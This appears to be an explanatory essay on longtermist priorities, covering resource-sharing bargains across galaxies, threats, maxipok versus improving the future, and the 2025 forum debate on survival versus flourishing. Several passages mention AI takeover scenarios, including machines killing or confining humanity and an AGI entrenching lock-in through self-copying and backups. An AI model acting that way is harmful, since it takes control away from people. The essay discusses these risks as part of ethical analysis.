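Trade helps much less when two groups each want as much as possible of different things. If each has a very particular idea of the best use of matter, a mixed use will probably be poor by both standards, so they can do little better than keep their own shares. Groups that seem similar can have the least to offer each other. For example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either could from trading with an environmentalist.

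This matters because people with selfish aims may also want as many galaxies as possible, perhaps to make thousands of blissful copies of themselves or to build more monuments than their rivals. Forethought guesses that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in N of those whose preferences are roughly linear. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would be only about 1% of that group. Even if all of them had found the right view, they might control only about 1% of the galaxies that the group divides among its members.

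The same kind of bargain could work between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which these minds get the vast majority of resources and humans get some. Humans could still be better off, because a world with many digital minds would produce far more. If total output became a thousand times as large and humans kept 1% of it, they would have ten times what they have now. The summary leaves open whether aiming for this would be morally permissible, since it could mean favouring humans just because they are human.

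### Ordinary aims nearby, unusual aims far away

*Stratified Utopia* proposes a way to divide space in such a bargain. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children or going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values need limited resources and mostly concern places and times close to us, while exotic values are better satisfied with more resources and apply equally to distant galaxies. The essay therefore divides space into concentric shells, with the region around Earth going to mundane values and everything further away to exotic ones.

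The inner shells contain a humane version of the present world, followed by societies with better institutions, longer lives and greater abundance. Shells further out contain redesigned bodies, virtual worlds and minds that aren't human. In the outermost shells, matter takes whatever form is best according to some idealised theory, and there might be no one who can feel or choose.

A small model shows why both sides could agree. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to people with exotic aims, and y their share of distant resources. The two sides value a division at

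100(1 − x) + (1 − y) for the mundane side, and x + 100y for the exotic side.

An equal split gives each side 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. This division is also the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, because it maximises the product of the two sides' gains over an equal split.

The essay favors dividing space between the two sides over dividing time. If mundane values had the whole universe for a million years and exotic values then took over, people on Earth would eventually lose the right to stay, and their descendants might have to make way for whatever use of matter produces the most pleasure. People who care about their culture usually want it to continue, so this arrangement would fail the condition on human culture even though that culture would have lasted a very long time.

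Suppose we apply the idea to the minimal conditions and give 1% of the 10^22 reachable stars to people who care mainly about them. The other 99% goes to people who want scale. We measure success for the first group with the curve x/(x + 0.25) and for the second by the share of stars they control:

| Arrangement | Minimal-conditions side | Scale side |
|---|---|---|
| A contest with even odds, where the loser gets nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
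| Half the stars each | about 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% and 99% | about 1 | 0.99 |
| One star, and all the rest | 0.80 | about 1 |

One per cent is 10^20 stars, or about 200 million galaxies, which leaves plenty of room for different ways of living. Even if aliens took most of the universe first, one per cent of what was left would probably be enough. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so one per cent would be at least a thousand galaxies.

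This also helps someone who is unsure which side is right. The 1% and 99% arrangement gives up at most 1% of the achievable value on either measure. No other arrangement can improve her average by much more than 1%, however she weighs the two views, so she doesn't have to find the right scale for comparing them.

Forethought reaches a similar practical conclusion, that we should aim to give a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. But *Stratified Utopia* gives its own outcome only about a 5% chance, from multiplying four rough estimates. These are 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence, 45% that people with different kinds of value still want different things when the division happens, and 30% that the division lasts. People with mundane values might start to want distant stars after long reflection,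 or might tell machines to make them as rich as possible. The chance that they also respect a bargain for billions of years is hard to estimate.

### Suffering and threats in the distant regions

The 1% share can protect human culture, but it can't guarantee autonomy for people elsewhere or prevent astronomical suffering. If people in the other 99% used one star in a million to create misery, there would be about 10^16 such stars. The minimal-conditions side could then have a perfect region of its own and still think the future was terrible.

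A bargain would therefore need rules that apply everywhere, such as a ban on creating minds that suffer. These rules might reduce the scale side's output only slightly. If inspections and the loss of some useful programs reduced it by 1%, the scale side's score would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. But compliance could be difficult to check. *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that stop information from flowing inward, so that people near Earth can find meaning in ordinary life without thinking about the strange things happening elsewhere. Those people couldn't check whether the other side was keeping its promises, so the bargain would need inspectors outside the firewall whom both sides trust.

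Threats to cause suffering unless someone meets a demand could do more damage than neglect, and a universe full of different moral views offers many opportunities for them. MacAskill calculates the effect if 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats. Even the worst threats reduce the future's value by only two percentage points if bad counts as much as good, but they make the future worse than extinction if bad counts a hundred times as much, since 99 − 100 = −1.

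Even threats that nobody carries out can ruin a bargain. People who refuse to make threats may have to give most of their resources to people who make them. Laws against blackmail might help, but Forethought doubts that all sides would accept a system that reliably prevents such threats. Existing laws mostly cover threats of crimes or serious harm. For example, it's legal to ask for money by saying that you will be sad without it, even if this distresses the other person. Nobody has found an objective rule that would prohibit every threat that could destroy value.

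### People who oppose expansion

On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling other stars is itself a catastrophe, and the best future keeps most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. People with these views want no one, including themselves, to use distant resources. If their concern grows with the number of stars, they want to keep empty the same stars that the scale side wants to settle. Leaving 10% of the galaxies empty would give them only 10% of what they want, and each further galaxy left empty would be one fewer for the scale side.

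A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias are actively bad by other people's standards. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another thinks life in a fully managed environment would be torture. The essay's author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they would care far more about distant regions than about Earth. They might accept wild nature on Earth in exchange for a promise not to spread it. This is close to what Tomasik hoped for, and it seems a realistic trade as long as the opponents object mainly to suffering. Someone who thinks any space settlement is wrong would gain much less from it.

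Conflicts can also arise over a single place, and having more galaxies doesn't resolve them. The author conceded that some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it.

### Unequal bargaining power

The result in the model of nearby and distant resources depends on an equal starting point. Suppose the exotic side already controls 99% of all resources and keeps them if the two sides don't agree. It then starts with a score of 99.99, and the mundane side starts with 1.01. Nash's solution gives the exotic side every distant star and about 49% of the nearby resources, which leaves the mundane side with a score of 51 instead of 100. If the mundane side starts with nothing, it gets nothing because it has nothing to offer.

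Giving a small share of resources to the minimal conditions may take little from the scale side, but that side may still have no reason to do it. The more powerful side would need some goodwill or some doubt about its own view. Concentrated power makes the problem worse, since a small group may contain nobody who cares about the conditions. Majority rule has dangers too. Forethought notes that a majority could ban things that matter little to most people but a great deal to a minority, such as the distant projects that the scale side wants.

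An early agreement might help the weaker side, because no one yet knows what they will want after much more reflection, or how much power they will have. But it locks in the mistakes of the people who make it.

### A risk that nobody can divide

We can divide the stars between the two sides, but the side that wants scale can't limit the risk to its own share. If an attempt to reach the larger future ends in extinction, both sides lose their shares.

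Suppose the minimal-conditions side already has common-sense utopia, which it values at 0.8. The scale side offers it 1% of the reachable universe, which it values at almost 1, if it agrees to an expansion with probability r of killing everyone. The offer is worth about 1 − r, so the minimal-conditions side should accept any risk below about 20%. Both sides can therefore gain from an expansion with a 5% risk, even though the minimal-conditions side would prefer no risk.

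The two sides can't make a deal over the standard gamble, because its risk is 90%. Even if the scale side promised every star it reached, the offer would be worth at most 0.1 to the cautious side. The cautious side is already near the limit of what it wants, so the winners would have nothing to compensate it with. Trade works well for dividing a large future once people have reached it safely, but it can't settle whether to take an extreme gamble to get there.

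A lottery over who decides wouldn't help much either. If each side had an even chance of choosing between common-sense utopia and the standard gamble, the chance of extinction would be 45%. On the linear view, the lottery is worth 1.5 common-sense utopias. On the curve x/(x + 0.25), it is worth 0.45, little more than half the value of a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which is 0.8.

The two sides could try to separate their risks instead. If settlers took a dangerous gamble so far away that failure could destroy only their own region, the people near Earth could let them go ahead. This works only if distance protects the people near Earth, which it might not do against a self-copying weapon or a hostile civilisation that spreads. The settlers would also have to leave safely.

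Because waiting puts so few galaxies out of reach, the scale side could also agree to wait until both sides thought the risk was acceptable. It would have to trust the cautious side not to keep asking for more time, so the agreement would need a standard of safety that both sides could check.

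## What follows for priorities: securing survival or improving the future

People who want to help the distant future can try to make humanity more likely to survive or try to make the future better if it does. This choice is less clear-cut than one between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble on something larger, which nobody faces today. The right balance between securing survival and improving the future depends heavily on how much of the achievable value a merely good future would have.

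### Maxipok

Nick Bostrom's maxipok, the best-known rule for such decisions, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Extinction and permanent global tyranny would both count as existential catastrophes. Forethought points out that humans could even survive such a catastrophe, for example if machines took over, created nothing of value and conserved us as we conserve giant pandas.

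Whether maxipok supports keeping common-sense utopia depends on the value function. If common-sense utopia has 80% of the achievable value, it is an OK outcome, and the standard gamble cuts the chance of an OK outcome from 100% to 10%, so maxipok rules out the gamble. On a linear view, a civilisation that stays around one star forever loses nearly all its potential, so a permanent common-sense utopia is an existential catastrophe, and even twenty of them would be. A linear theorist who followed maxipok would give up common-sense utopia for a one-in-a-million chance of settling every reachable star.

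In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought's William MacAskill and Guive Assadi look for an assumption that would justify the rule. The assumption, which they call Dichotomy, is that likely futures are either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce anything in between. If so, we can improve the future only by making a high-value future more likely.

Bostrom expected something like this because he thought sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls everything might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change the regime's goals. Dichotomy could also be supported by a low cap on value, or by the best use of resources being far better than any other, since a future that missed that use would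 then be almost worthless.

Their more general objection is that different groups may divide the future's resources. If one group controls 30% of the stars and uses them perfectly, while the others waste theirs, a linear theorist should value the future at about 30% of its potential. With a thousand independent groups, each with a 10% chance of using its share well, the total would nearly always be close to 10%. Surviving futures would then cluster after all, but we could still raise the value they cluster around by improving each group's chance, which Dichotomy rules out.

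### A safer world that is slightly worse

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which we waste the time or money instead. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action's impact is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

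The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government is worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Forming the government gives an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.99 without it. Following Maxipok would still mean forming the government. On these figures, the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

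The 5% loss stipulated in the example is a loss of value, not of wellbeing. On the capped curve x/(x + 0.25), a civilisation of 20 utopias that lost 5% of its wellbeing would lose less than 0.1% of its value, so accepting that loss to remove a 1% risk of extinction would be well worth it. But the government in the example damages diversity and autonomy, two of the minimal conditions. People who put those conditions first may think this damage reduces value by far more than 5%.

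### Whether large losses already count as catastrophes

Defenders of maxipok can reply that existential catastrophe already covers most of what MacAskill and Assadi worry about. On this view, most bad lock-ins would leave us with less than a tenth of what we could otherwise have achieved. That loss would be permanent and drastic, so preventing it is part of reducing existential risk.

This reply works well for some versions of the example. Suppose the world government had a 5% chance of leading to permanent tyranny and otherwise did no harm. The expected loss would still be 5%, but forming the government would raise existential risk from 1% to 5%, so maxipok would correctly rule it out. The rule goes wrong only when the loss is certain and moderate. How well it works in practice therefore depends on how often lock-in would cause moderate losses. Dividing the stars among groups with different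 values seems a likely way for that to happen.

Defenders of maxipok could instead count moderate losses as catastrophes, but then the rule ignores how bad each catastrophe is. Suppose any future worth less than 0.9 of the achievable value counts as a catastrophe. Plan A has a 60% chance of a future worth 0.95 and otherwise leads to extinction. Plan B has a 55% chance of the same future and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.85. Maxipok favours plan A, although its expected value is 0.57 and plan B's is 0.905.

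A better defence of maxipok is that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. One counterexample doesn't settle that. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on what kind of future to build. MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their examples include the rights of digital minds and the rules for claiming resources in space. This approach covers more cases than maxipok, but it requires people to estimate small changes in value, and they may have no reliable way to do so.

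### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill's argument for working on the quality of the future multiplies two quantities: the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% and 10%, giving a product of 0.08.

Eliminating the risk would raise the product to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the second figure from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

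The 10% carries most of the argument. The table keeps the chance of survival at 80% and varies the value of the future given survival:

| Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (common-sense utopia on Forethought's unbounded view) | 0.00002 | 0.79992 | about 40,000 |
| 10% (MacAskill's figure) | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
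| 40% (an even chance of common-sense utopia at 80%, otherwise nothing) | 0.08 | 0.48 | 6 |
| 80% (common-sense utopia for certain, on a bounded view) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

If survival guarantees a common-sense utopia with 80% of the achievable value, the two problems are equally large. The top row is also odd because Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) counts humanity as surviving only if the future isn't within 0.1 percentage points of worthless. On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia is within that margin, so reaching it and stopping there would count as failing to survive.

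Much of the work of improving the future should appeal to both sides. In the third row, a person with a bounded view could raise the value of the future from 40% to 80% just by making sure that survival leads to common-sense utopia. Preventing a permanent tyranny would help with this, and would also help someone who wants to settle the galaxies. The two sides disagree about the importance of going beyond common-sense utopia, which adds the last 20% of the value on the bounded view and nearly all of it on the linear view.

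These figures also assume that the value of the future doesn't depend on whether it needed saving. Forethought illustrates the problem with two equally likely worlds. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the possible value, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve only 1%. If we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world. The future we have saved is then worth 1.9% on average, rather than the 10% average across the two worlds, so each percentage point of survival is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed.

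If we die out, another civilisation might use the stars instead. Forethought thinks another species would more likely than not develop civilisation on Earth if only humans disappeared, and that aliens are about as likely as not to settle our region of space if no civilisation from Earth does. This reduces the value of human survival for someone who cares about happy lives wherever they are, but not for someone who wants human culture to continue.

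### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

A large problem isn't a good priority if nobody can do much about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. Most people want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so they are receptive to warnings about survival, but hardly anyone is asking for better use of other galaxies. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment without anyone's permission, while rules about space or the rights of digital minds usually need governments to agree. Some of these questions will also arise late enough that advanced AI could do most of the work on them, and early efforts may turn out to be irrelevant.

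Forethought replies that preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked just as hopeless a decade earlier, until researchers found useful things to do and founded organisations to do them. It guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than securing survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two differences roughly cancel out. It also thinks the problem is about 100 times larger in scale, which would make improving the future a much higher priority. MacAskill claims only that the two goals are of similar priority, which suggests that he doesn't fully trust the figures.

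Mogensen objected in Tremlett's symposium that the effects of even successful efforts might not last. MacAskill's answer was lock-in, and Forethought describes how that could happen. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload earlier versions to check that its goals hadn't changed. A dictator who secured ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, and if AGI arrived in that time, the regime might never end. Effects of early events that would normally fade could therefore become permanent.

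If only extinction had lasting effects, that would support maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, rather than maxipok. A civilisation of machines that had killed every human would count as surviving, even if it created nothing of value.

Lock-in can make mistakes permanent too, so Forethought also recommends delaying irreversible decisions, for example through a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

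### Negative futures and aiming too high

The multiplication assumes that the future is good on average if humanity survives. If its expected value is −10% of the best feasible future, making survival certain lowers the overall expected value by 0.02, while making the future perfect raises it by 0.88. Pessimism therefore strengthens the case for improving the future over securing survival, although this would mostly mean preventing horrors. MacAskill estimates that bads like suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. He suspects that pursuing good outcomes is still usually a higher priority than preventing bad ones, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bad things, but he says he is far from certain.

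Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, answered readers' objections on the forum during Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026). One reader complained in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series assumes a positive future. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore. He also warned that scoring futures as a share of the best feasible one can be misleading. A future that scores 0.00001 sounds barren, but its joys and discoveries could far exceed everything humanity has experienced so far.

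Another reader questioned the image of the best futures as an island that humanity is trying to reach, and preferred to think of society as the ship, already drifting through better and worse waters. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect us to miss the island, so why not improve the ship and settle for reliably better waters?

Moorhouse partly agreed. The plan with the best chance of a great future might be to give one group all the power and hope that it chooses well, but that could easily be a terrible plan overall. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of the best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction, while another has a 4% chance of it and otherwise leads to a future half as good. The second plan's expected value is 0.52, more than ten times the first's, even though it makes the best future less likely. Aiming only for the best future, like following maxipok, means maximizing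 the chance of crossing some threshold while ignoring how good or bad things are on either side of it.

He therefore defended aiming for great futures as a rough guide to expected value, not a replacement for it. If the plan with the highest expected value were a desperate bet, he thought people could still refuse it, because the plan with the best prospects isn't always the right one to choose. In practice, he hoped aiming high and improving things step by step would mostly lead to the same actions. Opposing extreme concentrations of power, for example, seems sensible either way. But the two approaches can conflict, since the nearest improvement sometimes makes the best future harder to reach.

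### The 2025 debate

MacAskill posed the standard gamble in a symposium that was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025). Readers voted on the statement that, "on the margin", working on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The forum's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, without totals.

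An exact total would be hard to interpret anyway, because voters disagreed about what the statement meant. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. Under this definition, an AI that killed every human and then built a lasting civilisation would not have caused extinction. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore counted most work against AI takeover as improving the future, and voted against the statement. William Kiely thought the definition changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored it and voted in favour. Two people who both considered preventing AI takeover the top priority could therefore have voted differently.

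Tremlett suggested a revision that would count an AI takeover as extinction if the AI wasn't conscious or morally valuable. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what is morally valuable would then disagree about what counts as extinction. MacAskill proposed splitting the question into four aims: ensuring that there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better.

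The comparison depends heavily on how "survival" is defined. One commenter in *Discussion Thread* put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at around 1%. If "survival" means avoiding only that, its chance is 99%, and a takeover by worthless AI counts as survival but lowers the average value of surviving futures. With the overall expected value still at 0.08, making survival certain adds 0.0008, while making every surviving future perfect adds 0.91. The change in definition alone raises the ratio from 36 to about 1,100.

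Some people who agreed about the stakes disagreed about tractability. A commenter named Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much harder. Tremlett added that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad now, and that most moral views at least recommend preventing extinction. Another participant worried about conflict, since capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5% less for everyone else. Preventing extinction doesn't create this rivalry.

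jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, doubted that the debate was worth having, because few projects predictably help with one aim and not the other. This seems right about promoting democracy or preventing a great-power war, for instance. It seems wrong about the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, which would help survival only by making the future worse.

### Viatopia and the cost of waiting

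If we don't know which future is best, we could aim to put ourselves in a good position to choose. MacAskill calls this position viatopia, where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that in viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. One proposal is a "long reflection", in which humanity would think for a long time before doing anything irreversible.

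Viatopia could look much like common-sense utopia to the people living in it. The main difference is that they could still decide to leave the solar system, whereas people in common-sense utopia, as MacAskill first described it, never do. Viatopia would give those who want the minimal conditions secured most of what they want while leaving nearly all the stars available to those who want scale, so the two sides wouldn't have to settle their disagreement first.

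By Ord's figures, a pause of 10,000 years would lose us only about two millionths of the galaxies we could reach. The risk of extinction during the pause could matter far more. At 0.1% per century, humanity would have almost a 10% chance of dying out before the pause ended. Losing those galaxies would matter more only if the risk were below about one in 50 million per century.

A linear theorist should therefore keep waiting only while each century of waiting raises the chance of a successful expansion by a larger proportion than the risk it brings. With a 50% chance of success and a 0.1% risk per century, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance rises by more than 0.05 percentage points per century. If expansion would itself protect humanity from some dangers, there is less reason to wait.

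Waiting in viatopia could end the disagreement if the odds improve enough. For a civilisation 20 times as large, the break-even probability of success is 5% on the linear view and 81% on the capped curve. If research raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%, both sides should accept the gamble. If research raises it only to 60%, the gamble is still worth taking on the linear view but not on the capped curve, so waiting will only have postponed the disagreement.

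Someone would also have to enforce the wait, because a few settlers who left early could claim distant stars. A government strong enough to stop them everywhere might also be able to prevent expansion forever, or to suppress the variety of moral views that viatopia is supposed to protect.

### A gamble for people alive today

How much we lose by waiting depends heavily on whether we count only the people alive now. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counted all the lives the future might contain and concluded that safety mattered far more than speed. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, he asks when developing it would be best for people who already exist, who will otherwise grow old and die.

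Such people might accept very high risks. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, success would give them 1,400 healthy years, and failure would kill them at once. If only the number of years matters, they break even if the chance of success is 40/1,400, or about 3%. They should then accept a risk of death of up to about 97%, which is higher than the 90% risk of extinction in the standard gamble.

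But the same standard gives existing people no reason to take the standard gamble. Nineteen more utopias full of other people wouldn't lengthen their lives, and losing the gamble could end them. Their reason to hurry is that they have no secure long future to lose.

Delay also does serious harm by this standard. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence could have saved them, a year's delay loses a share of the benefit more than 30 million times as large as it would if only reachable galaxies mattered. The delay could still be worthwhile if a year of safety research raised the chance of success from, say, 80% to 85%.

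People alive now may care about more than how long they live. One commenter in *Discussion Thread* wrote that most of them probably want their family, their culture or humanity to have happy descendants. Another replied that most people care little about anyone beyond their grandchildren. If the first commenter is right, even a theory that counts only existing people should give some weight to humanity's survival, and the acceptable risk could be well below 97%.

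Much of what existing people could gain from a better future, such as longer and healthier lives, doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. A society that already had these benefits could wait for better odds without sacrificing the people alive at the time. Bostrom's calculation is therefore mainly relevant to how much risk to take to reach a secure and open future, and much less to whether to risk that future for a better one.
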